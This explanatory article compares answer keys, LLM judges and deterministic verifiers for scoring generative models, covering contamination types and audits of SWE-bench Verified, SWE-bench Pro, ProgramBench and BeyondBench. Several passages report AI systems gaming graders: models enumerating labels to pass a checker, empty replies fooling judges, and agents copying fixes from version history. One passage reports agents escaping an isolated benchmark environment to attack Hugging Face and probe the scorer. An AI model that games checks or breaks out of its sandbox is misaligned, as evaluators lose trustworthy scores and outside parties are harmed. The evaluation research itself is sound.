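# Scoring generative models with a deterministic verifier instead of a fixed benchmark

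## Answer keys, judges and verifiers

A generative model is a program that produces new text, code, images, molecules or designs in response to a request. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), which produces text. Researchers measure what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and grading its outputs. Many benchmarks are fixed, meaning that every evaluation uses the same tasks and each task has an answer key, a stored correct answer to compare with the model's. Some evaluations instead use a verifier, a program that tests whether each output does what the task asked and accepts or rejects it. The verifier may be a solver, a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a simulator that plays out a plan.

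Scoring with a deterministic verifier suits tasks whose solutions are hard to produce but easy to check, including tasks nobody has solved yet. It also removes some, but not all, of the ways a model can score well without the ability being tested.

### One task graded three ways

Seven roads join five towns, A to E: AB, BC, CD, DE, EA, AC and BD. The task is to list each town once, in an order where a road joins each town to the next and the last town to the first. Mathematicians call such a round trip a Hamiltonian cycle. Suppose a model answers A, C, B, D, E.

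The answer key lists the trip A, B, C, D, E, so a program that compares the two lists rejects the answer A, C, B, D, E. But the answer is correct, because the roads AC, CB, BD, DE and EA all exist. A more careful comparison could accept the key's trip started from another town or travelled backwards, but A, C, B, D, E is a different trip, and only a key that listed every solution would cover it.

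An LLM judge is a language model that receives the task and the output and returns a grade. Human experts can grade outputs too, but they are slower and more expensive. A judge can recognise a solution that isn't in any answer key. But it reads the output as text and may not look up all five roads. If the explanation sounds confident, the judge might accept the answer A, B, D, C, E, although no road joins C and E.

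A verifier for this task checks that the list has five different towns and looks up five pairs of towns in the list of roads. It accepts A, C, B, D, E and rejects A, B, D, C, E. It is deterministic, meaning that it returns the same verdicts every time it runs.

In the strict sense, a verifier is a function V(x, y) that takes a task x and an output y and returns 1 to accept the output or 0 to reject it. Researchers in the field use the term more loosely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, a kind of training guided by a grader's verdicts. It defines a verifier as V(x, y, y\*), where y\* is a trusted reference, and includes answer-key comparison and LLM judges. A strict verifier does not take a reference. Software tests are a borderline case because each test stores the result that a correct program must give on some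 input. But it does not store the program, and any program that gives the right results passes. The tests are therefore part of the task, and running them is verification in the strict sense.

Every grader can err in two directions. A false acceptance is a verdict of 1 on an output that does not do what the task intended. A false rejection is a verdict of 0 on an output that does. Let a be the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts and r the share of right outputs that it rejects. If a model really solves a share p of the tasks, its expected score is

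(1 − r)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − r)p.

Gupta and Joshi use the same expression for the reward that a model receives in training. With a = 0.10 and r = 0.20, a model that solves nothing scores 10%, a model that solves 30% of the tasks scores 31%, and a model that solves 60% scores 52%. The 30-point gap between the last two shrinks to 21 points. This example assumes that the error rates are the same for all models. The distortion is worse if one model produces a form of output that the verifier often wrongly accepts, because its score then rises even though it solves no more tasks.

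Graders differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, one study in the review found that a rule-based comparison with the key rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Deterministic programs can misgrade answers too. Gupta and Joshi also describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a general rule. Its checker had no bug, but it tested only the labels that the rule produced, which was less than its designers intended. Models trained against that checker listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, in one model's case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

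### Errors in the answer key

Scoring against an answer key can go wrong even when every comparison is accurate, because the stored answer may be false. The clearest recent case is FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains and keeps almost entirely private. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model earns a point by submitting a short program that returns the correct answer, often an integer.

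On 11 May 2026, a notice on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its changelog, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. These changes affected 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set. The changelog doesn't give the cause of each fault, so some may have been in the questions rather than the stored answers. If all of them had been wrong answers, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 58% on the old version.

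FrontierMath's difficulty and privacy made it attractive, but they probably also helped its errors last. Checking a stored answer to such a hard problem takes about as much expert work as solving it, and few outsiders see the problems.

Publishing the questions does not guarantee a clean key either. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review each question and answer, had several models attempt each question up to eight times, and left the decision to a second group of experts. They passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revised group can include items whose only fault was in the published reasoning, so these numbers are not a count of wrong answers. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected set, and 30 to 40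 points on the items where the original question or answer was wrong. Most of that gain seems to come from undoing false rejections. Some of it could come from the review process, because the models' attempts may have drawn the experts' attention to answers that models tend to give.

A verifier uses code instead of stored answers, which could be false, but a fault in that code can affect every task at once. One repair then fixes them all, whereas Epoch AI had to correct its 135 problems individually.

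### What sways a judge

An LLM judge needs no answer key, and it may be the only affordable grader for essays, advice and other work that no program can check. But its verdicts also depend on features unrelated to correctness.

Language models used as judges sometimes accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model began replying only with openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting. They then tested ten such replies, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. Each judge had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to say whether the reply agreed with it. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of the empty replies, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. On questions from AIME, an American mathematics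 competition, Llama-3-70B accepted a blank space 95.1% of the time.

These judges are old by now, and training can fix this particular weakness. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned judges on data that included 20,000 contentless openings labelled as wrong, the acceptance rate for the ten replies fell almost to zero. It is less clear whether such training protects against other tricks. Gupta and Joshi cite a later search through judges' own likely outputs. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the search found phrases with false acceptance rates above 90%, though these are worst-case rates rather than typical ones.

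Layout also affects judges' verdicts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose, so a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so zero means no bias and 1 means that markdown always wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3-70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. The human sample is small, but the wide gap suggests that readability alone doesn't explain the judges' preference.

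Newer judges no longer show some of these biases but still show others. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, added a single irrelevant cue, and counted how many verdicts changed beyond those that change when a judge receives the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for five judges from 2026, compared with 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024. On pairs of mathematics and science answers, padding and emotional wording still lowered the rate at which judges picked the better answer, from 94% to 77% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 97% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Part of the drop may be sound judgement, because both answers in each of these pairs reach the right result and differ in clarity, and rewriting an answer in an angry or fearful tone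 can make it less clear.

Length biases different judges in different directions, which makes it hard to correct for. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, when judges broke a tie between answers that people had rated equal, they chose the longer one in 68.7% of cases. But all five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were biased against padding, and too often rejected the better answer when it was the padded one.

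Some facts are not available to a judge. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools) whose plausible answer received scores of 0.85 or more from two LLM judges. A deterministic check of the agent's log gave the answer 0.000 because the agent had never opened the document its answer depended on. This is a single case study, and such a check is possible only where there is a machine-readable record of which documents existed and who could see them.

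### Finding a solution and checking one

Verifiers are practical when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. This difference in difficulty is called the generator-verifier gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to two older distinctions, between recall and recognition in memory research and between finding and checking solutions in computer science.

The gap between checking a round trip and finding one is already large with 20 towns. Checking a proposed trip takes 20 look-ups in the list of roads, but there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, different trips to consider. Clever search avoids most of them, but no known method is fast on every map. Such a method can exist only if P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a verifier already has a generator of sorts,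 because they can propose candidates and test each in turn, so the gap lies in how much computation the search takes.

The gap appears in trained models as well as in theory. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), small language models learned from examples to tell valid round trips from invalid ones without learning to produce valid ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports something similar for difficult mathematics. Three models graded the steps of their own solutions, and on most problems they graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

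Verifying an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because one is enough, while a verifier must still tell right from wrong for any answer submitted. The textbook example is writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no program can decide for every possible program whether it stops. A workable verifier would run each submission for a minute and reject any that is still running. It would never accept a program that runs forever, but it would wrongly reject programs that take more than a minute to stop.

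Accepting many outputs has an advantage for testing, because there is no single correct answer for a model to memorise. The five-town map allows two different trips, and a model can write each from five starting points in two directions, so 20 of the 120 possible orderings pass. However, a model can still memorise any one of the 20. If every evaluation uses the same map and somebody has posted a solution online, a model can pass by repeating it, and the verifier will be correct to accept it. Blind guessing also succeeds one time in six, so a score on this task means little without a random baseline, which is the score of a stated procedure that uses no model.

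### Five routes for contamination

Contamination is information about the answer that reaches the model other than through the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides it into five types. In one, the information arrives during the evaluation itself. In the other four, it arrives during training and is about the test item, the material behind the item, the event that later settled the question, or the general pattern to which the item belongs.

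| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A public benchmark and its answers enter the training data through a web crawl | Keep the items private; remove copies from the training data |
| Derivative | A private genomics benchmark draws on published case reports, and the model trained on those reports | Track the sources; write items that no single source answers |
| Temporal | An item asks for a prediction of which gene causes a disease, and the training data include the later discovery | Ask only about matters still unresolved when the training data end |
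| Distributional | A new word problem follows a very common template, and the model fails once names or numbers change | Vary the items without changing the skill they test; produce new ones with a published generator |
| Acquired | An agent working on a software bug finds the fix in the project's version history during the test | Clean and isolate the test environment; review the record of the run |

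The order of the rows matters because the usual remedy for each type of contamination does not prevent the type below it. A private test set, the standard precaution, prevents only direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues classify contamination as direct, rather than derivative, if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrased or translated test item therefore counts as direct, even though a search for matching text would miss it. In one experiment they cite, training on rephrased test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4.

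Distributional contamination is harder to identify, because every model learns from patterns and some of that learning is the skill being tested. The proposed test is to choose a set of harmless changes before scoring, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant clause, and report scores on the original and altered items side by side. A difference larger than chance is evidence of contamination, but not proof.

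Acquired contamination occurs when an agent obtains the answer to a task during a run. The agent may find the answer in the test environment or on the web, or it may break out of its isolation to get it. Because this contamination is a property of the run rather than the benchmark, a benchmark's makers cannot promise that it will be absent. Generating new tasks does not prevent it if the agent can reach their answers.

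Few published evaluations cover any of this in detail. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside reports, and found none that addressed all five types. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the rates for individual types are rough.

Looking up the solution is contamination because it changes what the model knows about the answer, and the defence is isolation. Tampering with the grader is gaming rather than contamination, because it changes what the scorer does with an answer that is already settled. The defence against gaming is a better scorer. When the scorer is a verifier, gaming shows up as false acceptance.

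The two can occur together in practice. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, escaped their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within hours, the agents had worked out the scheme that generates each task's "flag", the secret string that serves as its answer. This was acquired contamination, and it didn't require the break-in because the scheme could be recovered from the benchmark's published code. OpenAI first described the break-in as a way to obtain test solutions, but independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Angulo and colleagues leave this disagreement open and conclude that evaluators should record contamination, gaming and broken isolation separately.

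### How outputs are graded and what is asked

None of the remedies in the table is a verifier. A verifier determines how outputs are graded, while contamination in training depends on the tasks, particularly on whether they are fresh, meaning new to the model. A benchmark can have either a verifier or fresh tasks without the other. People often confuse the two, perhaps because puzzle benchmarks tend to have both. An instance generator, a program that produces new tasks of a given type and difficulty, supplies the puzzles, and a simulator checks the solutions.

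*LiveBench* uses fresh tasks but still relies on stored answers. It adds questions every month from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and scores replies against objective ground-truth values. This leaves little time for direct contamination, but each batch needs new correct answers, which can contain the kind of error that Epoch AI found. SWE-bench Verified, since retired, instead used a verifier on old tasks. It graded solutions to public programming problems with automated tests, which cannot show whether a model worked out a correct repair or remembered it. Humanity's Last Exam has fixed questions and stored answers, so it lacks the protection of either fresh tasks or a verifier.

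A verifier makes it easy to test models on new problems. A generator can produce thousands of road maps in a second, and a model can be tested on them without anyone first supplying a solution for each map, as an answer key would require. Angulo and colleagues credit a published generation procedure with reducing direct, temporal and distributional contamination together.

A verifier can also score answers to problems with no known solution, which an answer key cannot. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. Each requires a proof or disproof that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, will accept. The list is fixed, but when they compiled it there were no known solutions that training data could contain. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei goes further and argues that overfitting is not a concern for a valuable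 unsolved problem, because solving that one problem is the whole aim. That is true if the goal is the solution itself, but an open problem used to measure ability is protected only until somebody publishes an answer, which could then enter training data.

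## SWE-bench Verified: automated tests on public tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Its verifier runs automated tests on the code a model writes. Each task is to fix a bug that the project's developers had already fixed, and their fixes were on the web before the benchmark existed. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and gave it up 18 months later because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the tests rejected correct fixes and models had learned some of the published fixes.

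### How the tests grade a repair

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, drew on 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Users of such projects report bugs in posts called issues, and developers submit repairs as patches, which list the lines of code to remove and add. Each task pairs an issue with the patch that resolved it. One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites, whose login function queried the database even when it had received no username. Grading takes five steps:

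1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It sees neither the tests nor the developers' patch.
2. The model edits the code, and its edits form a new patch.
3. The evaluator applies this patch and runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. For the Django bug, such a test could attempt a login without a username and require zero database queries.
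4. The evaluator also runs tests that passed before the repair and must keep passing, for instance that ordinary users can still log in.
5. The verifier accepts the patch only if every test in both groups passes.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. "Verified" refers to that review.

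### Too narrow and too wide

Progress had slowed by early 2026, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person or model.

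In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the repair. For example, one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to add variable types to diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is in the developers' patch but isn't mentioned in the issue. A model that solves the problem without using that function name fails before its diagrams are checked.

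Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, meaning they checked for behaviour the task description did not request. For example, one task involved a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The task was to fix the function because it missed the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The developers had fixed this and two other issues in one patch, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues, which the task description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

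Both kinds of test cause false rejections. The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks on which o3 struggled, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had already reached. The audit was also poorly suited to finding false acceptances, because it left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. A test that accepts bad repairs makes a task easier to pass, so the task is more likely to be among those left out.

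### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of this name "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, about as much as the total gain of the preceding six months. Memorization may not explain all 31 solutions, since a model can sometimes guess a name from a project's naming conventions.

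The company then set up an automated interrogation. For every task, GPT-5 received the issue, the tests and the published repair, and had 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it knew. One judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People reviewed the strongest cases, and OpenAI published one for each of three models:

- **GPT-5.2** received the task's ID and part of the title of the Django login issue. It completed the title and wrote the line that the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`.
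- **Claude Opus 4.5** received the ID and subject of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the function, quoted a comment in the code word for word, and reproduced the four lines of code that the repair had changed.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task ID. It described the bug, a pattern that allowed a line break at the end of a username, and produced the repair with the right file, symbols and line numbers.

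The Gemini case is the most convincing. GPT-5.2 placed its line too early, before the code that looks for a username under another field name. There it could lock out users of sites that pass an email address instead, so the remembered patch might well have failed. The Astropy repair only deleted code, so Claude recalled the old version of the file, which is already included in the task. This shows that Claude was familiar with Astropy, but it is weaker evidence that Claude knew the repair.

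OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could sometimes reproduce a repair or details of a task description. It published examples rather than a rate, so nobody can correct a score for the effect. Under Angulo and colleagues' classification, much of this contamination is derivative, because the projects were public and their repairs would have been in the training data even if the benchmark had been secret.

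### Why a remembered repair passes

A memorised repair passes because it is a correct solution, as a memorised round trip does on the five-town map. If x is the task and y₀ is the developers' repair, then V(x, y₀) = 1 because the benchmark's makers kept only tests that y₀ passes. A model that has memorised y₀ can therefore pass without finding the fault or designing a remedy.

Song (2026) observed this in *Cross-Context Verification* by giving Claude Opus 4.6 nine benchmark tasks, each in five separate sessions. On two Django tasks, the login bug and the username pattern, the model wrote the same patch all five times, with no analysis, in about five seconds. These patches were identical or nearly identical to the published repairs. The model was given only the issue text and none of Django's code, yet the patches fitted the files and passed every test. On the tasks where it began by analysing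 the problem, it took about 18 seconds and its patches varied. The Astropy task from OpenAI's examples was in that group, which supports the doubt about it. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common recall is, and Song picked three of them because others had already reported contamination in them.

Narrow tests further increase the advantage of having memorized the patch. The score formula for an imperfect verifier assumed that the rate of false rejection, r, is the same for all models, but here r is lower for a contaminated model. A model that works out its own repair has to guess the name `get_annotation`, while a model that has memorized the patch can reproduce it, so the two would get different scores even if they were equally good at programming.

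Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how such hidden names affect failure rates on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or path that the description neither stated nor implied. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. The units might differ in other ways, so Ding also took the reference solution and withheld a single hidden name. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

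### SWE-bench Pro

In the February analysis, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, including 731 in its public part. The same questioning of models had found less contamination there, and no model could recite a complete repair. Within a day, an outsider had posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks. Many of its examples are false acceptances. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch that ignores the request can pass. Another task tests whether 3 is "not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4 but expects the answer "false", so a correct program fails. The project had copied that mistake into its own tests and later fixed it, but the benchmark kept the early version.

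OpenAI came to agree, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). Besides narrow tests and unstated requirements, they found misleading instructions and tests that let incomplete work pass. One task's instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

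The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass honestly, an uncontaminated model could have scored at most about 70%, so models passed some of the broken tasks. Lenient tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark, account for part of this. Copying probably contributed too. In mid-June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models were taking the solution from the project's version history, The Decoder reports.

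That leak can be closed by running models without network access and with all later version history deleted. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which logged a new version of its test setup two weeks after OpenAI gave up the benchmark, describes such runs. They prevent a model from looking up the repair but don't affect what it learned in training.

Newer benchmarks are designed to keep the repairs out of training data or to require more than passing tests. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses only ten tasks, drawn from code licensed from private companies. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of attempts. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores work on open-source projects against criteria for correctness and design, and gives zero to any solution that misses an essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has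 a stake in how such agents are measured.

### ProgramBench: copying a program's behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can recreate a whole program instead of repairing a reported issue. The team, most of them at Meta, compiled 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The model gets the user documentation and the compiled program, which it can run but not read. It has six hours and no internet access to write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way. Hidden tests compare the behaviour of the two programs on the same inputs. A typical task has 770 tests, and the model must pass them all.

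An AI agent wrote the tests by exploring each program and its source code. The team discarded tests that the original program failed even once, and tests that a dummy program could pass. Narrow tests like the `get_annotation` one can't arise, because the tests check only behaviour, not the names inside the code. Wide tests should be rare too, since the model can run the original program to see what it does.

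*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports that the hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data, use two commands that appear nowhere in the documentation the model receives. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and reported no undocumented commands, so their audit seems to have missed these. A model could find them only by guessing or remembering their names, which again favours contaminated models. In May 2026 none of nine models fully rebuilt a single program, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Those models are now old, and flawed tests may have caused some of the failures.

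The source code of all 200 ProgramBench programs is public. Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, argues in *ProgramBench Vetted*, its repaired set of 50, that this does not make ProgramBench as exposed as SWE-bench Verified. It says a model that has read a program's code may still be unable to reconstruct that code from the program's observed behaviour. It compares this to the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B.

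Some of the results suggest that models don't rely mainly on memory. Yang and colleagues required models to use a different language from the original, which should lower the score of a model that recites memorised code. Two Claude models' scores dropped noticeably, three GPT models' scores improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. Solutions that passed at least 75% of tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, against 3,068 for the originals, and used 3 files rather than 15, so the models were rarely copying out the source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation directly in *MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark of 25 programs. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that memory helps.

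Different-looking code can also come from memory, so neither a change of language nor an unfamiliar layout proves that the work is original. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to complete functions from their training data, then ran the results and the originals on the same inputs. They counted a function as memorised if the model's version behaved the same but read differently, and if a version of the model from before that training could not reproduce that behaviour. They found that 0.3% to 3.4% of functions were memorised in this way. Comparing the text would have missed over 90% of the cases they found by running the code.

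Those percentages are for functions of 10 to 50 lines, and the model's prompt included the function's opening and some of the preceding code. ProgramBench supplies no code, and its median program has 8,635 lines. But the largest model that Meeus and colleagues tested, with 32 billion parameters, memorised more than a smaller model from the same family, and frontier models are probably larger still. Memorised tests could also help, because the agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests could adapt the original projects' tests, which are as public as the code. On balance, Vetto's argument holds for whole programs and is weaker for their parts. A model can remember a formula, an odd rule or an expected output, but it is unlikely to remember thousands of lines that all work together, whereas on SWE-bench Verified one remembered line could be the entire answer.

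### Real work at low cost

There is a decent case for continuing to run tests like SWE-bench Verified. Unlike puzzle benchmarks, they use real bugs that people reported and others had to fix, and the grading is automatic. A model's attempt at a task costs about $1 to $10 on many coding benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, while a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode programs cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Hiring trained reviewers, as OpenAI does for its GDPval benchmark of professional tasks, is also expensive.

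Automated tests with known faults can still rank models. When Ding removed the tests that depended on hidden names, scores within individual projects shifted, but the overall ranking of agents held. This result comes from one benchmark, and removing those tests would not eliminate the advantage of a model that had memorised whole repairs.

SWE-bench tasks resemble real work less than they appear to. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, places agents in a simulated software company where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check for a successful change but completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Part of that gap arises because an assignment with many tests fails if any one of them does. But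 a SWE-bench task also comes with the problem already written down in one place, and putting together that description is a good part of a programmer's job.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, would keep such leaderboards only if each published an audit trail. The trail would list audit results, hidden requirements in the tests and checks for leaks, and give a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, that could mean reporting the score with and without the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. This would take almost no extra work, since the models have already run on all 500 tasks. The second score would correct for the faulty tests but not for memorised repairs.

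## Generated puzzles checked by a simulator

Developers had published the repairs used in SWE-bench before the benchmark existed, so a model could have seen them in training. An instance generator avoids that problem by producing new puzzles on demand, even after a model's training has ended. A simulator then plays out the model's answer and checks that every step obeys the rules and that the last one reaches the goal. This method protects well against puzzles repeated from the training data, but much less against new puzzles of a familiar kind. The puzzles can also be faulty, and in the best-known experiment of this kind some had no solution.

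### Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start in a tower on the left peg, largest at the bottom, and the player must rebuild it on the right peg. The player moves one disk at a time, takes only the top disk of a peg and never puts a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can go to the right peg, the other n − 1 must be on the middle peg, and afterwards they must move again to join it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

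The generator chooses n and writes a prompt with the rules, the starting position, the goal and the format for the answer, which is a list of moves such as "disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, graded such answers with a simulator that works in four steps:

1. It sets up the starting position.
2. For each move, it checks that both pegs exist, that there is a disk on the source peg, that the disk named in the move is on top, and that it would not land on a smaller one.
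3. If the move is legal, it updates the position and goes on to the next move. If not, it rejects the answer.
4. After the last move, it accepts the answer only if the whole tower is on the right peg.

In a two-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a model can move the small disk to the middle peg, the large disk to the right peg, and then the small disk onto the large one. The simulator accepts this solution. If the model instead moves the small disk to the right peg and then puts the large one on top of it, the simulator rejects the answer at the second move. The simulator doesn't require the shortest solution, so it accepts solutions with legal detours.

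The rules of the Tower of Hanoi are simple enough that the simulator should rarely accept an invalid solution. The generator is weaker than the simulator because, if the disks always start on the left peg, there is only one puzzle for each number of disks, and programming textbooks explain a method that solves them all.

### BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, has a much broader set of generators, covering 44 tasks. The 29 easy tasks are mostly arithmetic, counting and sorting on lists of numbers. In the five medium tasks, the model must give the next term of a sequence. The ten hard tasks include Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku, graph colouring and N-Queens, in which the model must place N queens on an N-by-N chessboard so that none attacks another. The medium and hard tasks come in 117 variations.

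For arithmetic and sorting, the program computes the right answer and compares the model's answer with it. For Sudoku and N-Queens, it uses a constraint solver to find every arrangement that satisfies the rules, and accepts any of them. Listing every solution is more work than the check requires, though. N-Queens on a 12-by-12 board has 14,200 solutions, while testing one answer against the rules takes 66 comparisons between pairs of queens.

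The check is weaker for the sequence tasks because any finite list of numbers fits more than one rule. A model that finds a reasonable rule other than the generator's may give a different next term and be marked wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues state that their verification produces no false acceptances or false rejections, but their tables suggest a fault. On geometric sequences, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B all averaged exactly 60%, with a standard deviation of 48.99 between variations. A model gets those two numbers if it answers every question correctly on three-fifths of the variations and none on the rest. Nearly every model, including one with a billion parameters, also scored exactly 60% for following the answer format. Either the generator or the code that reads the answers probably fails on the remaining variations, since dozens of models are unlikely to have all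 broken the format on the same ones. If so, no model can score above 92% on the medium suite.

The team tested 101 models, some of them also with tools. The tools were a calculator, web search and the ability to run Python code. The scores on the hard suite were:

| Model | No tools | Code only | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.9% |
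| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.6% | 41.8% | 45.2% |

In Srivastava and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 had tools and the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not. GPT-5 won by 12 points on hard tasks, which they suggest reflects innovations beyond scale, possibly including internal tool use. With the same tools the two models are level, and without tools GPT-OSS-120B is ahead.

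Scores fell sharply with puzzle size on some tasks. Models that solved 80% to 90% of 4-by-4 Sudokus solved under 10% of 9-by-9 ones, and most open models could solve Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six. The decline was gentler on graph colouring, where GPT-OSS fell from 100% to 77% as the graphs grew from 12 vertices to 40.

Web search added at most 1.5 points to GPT-5's score on the hard suite, but 16.4 points to its score on MATH-500, the fixed set of competition problems. This is good evidence that models cannot look up the puzzle answers during the test, though it does not show what they had learned from similar puzzles in training.

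### The odds of a repeated puzzle

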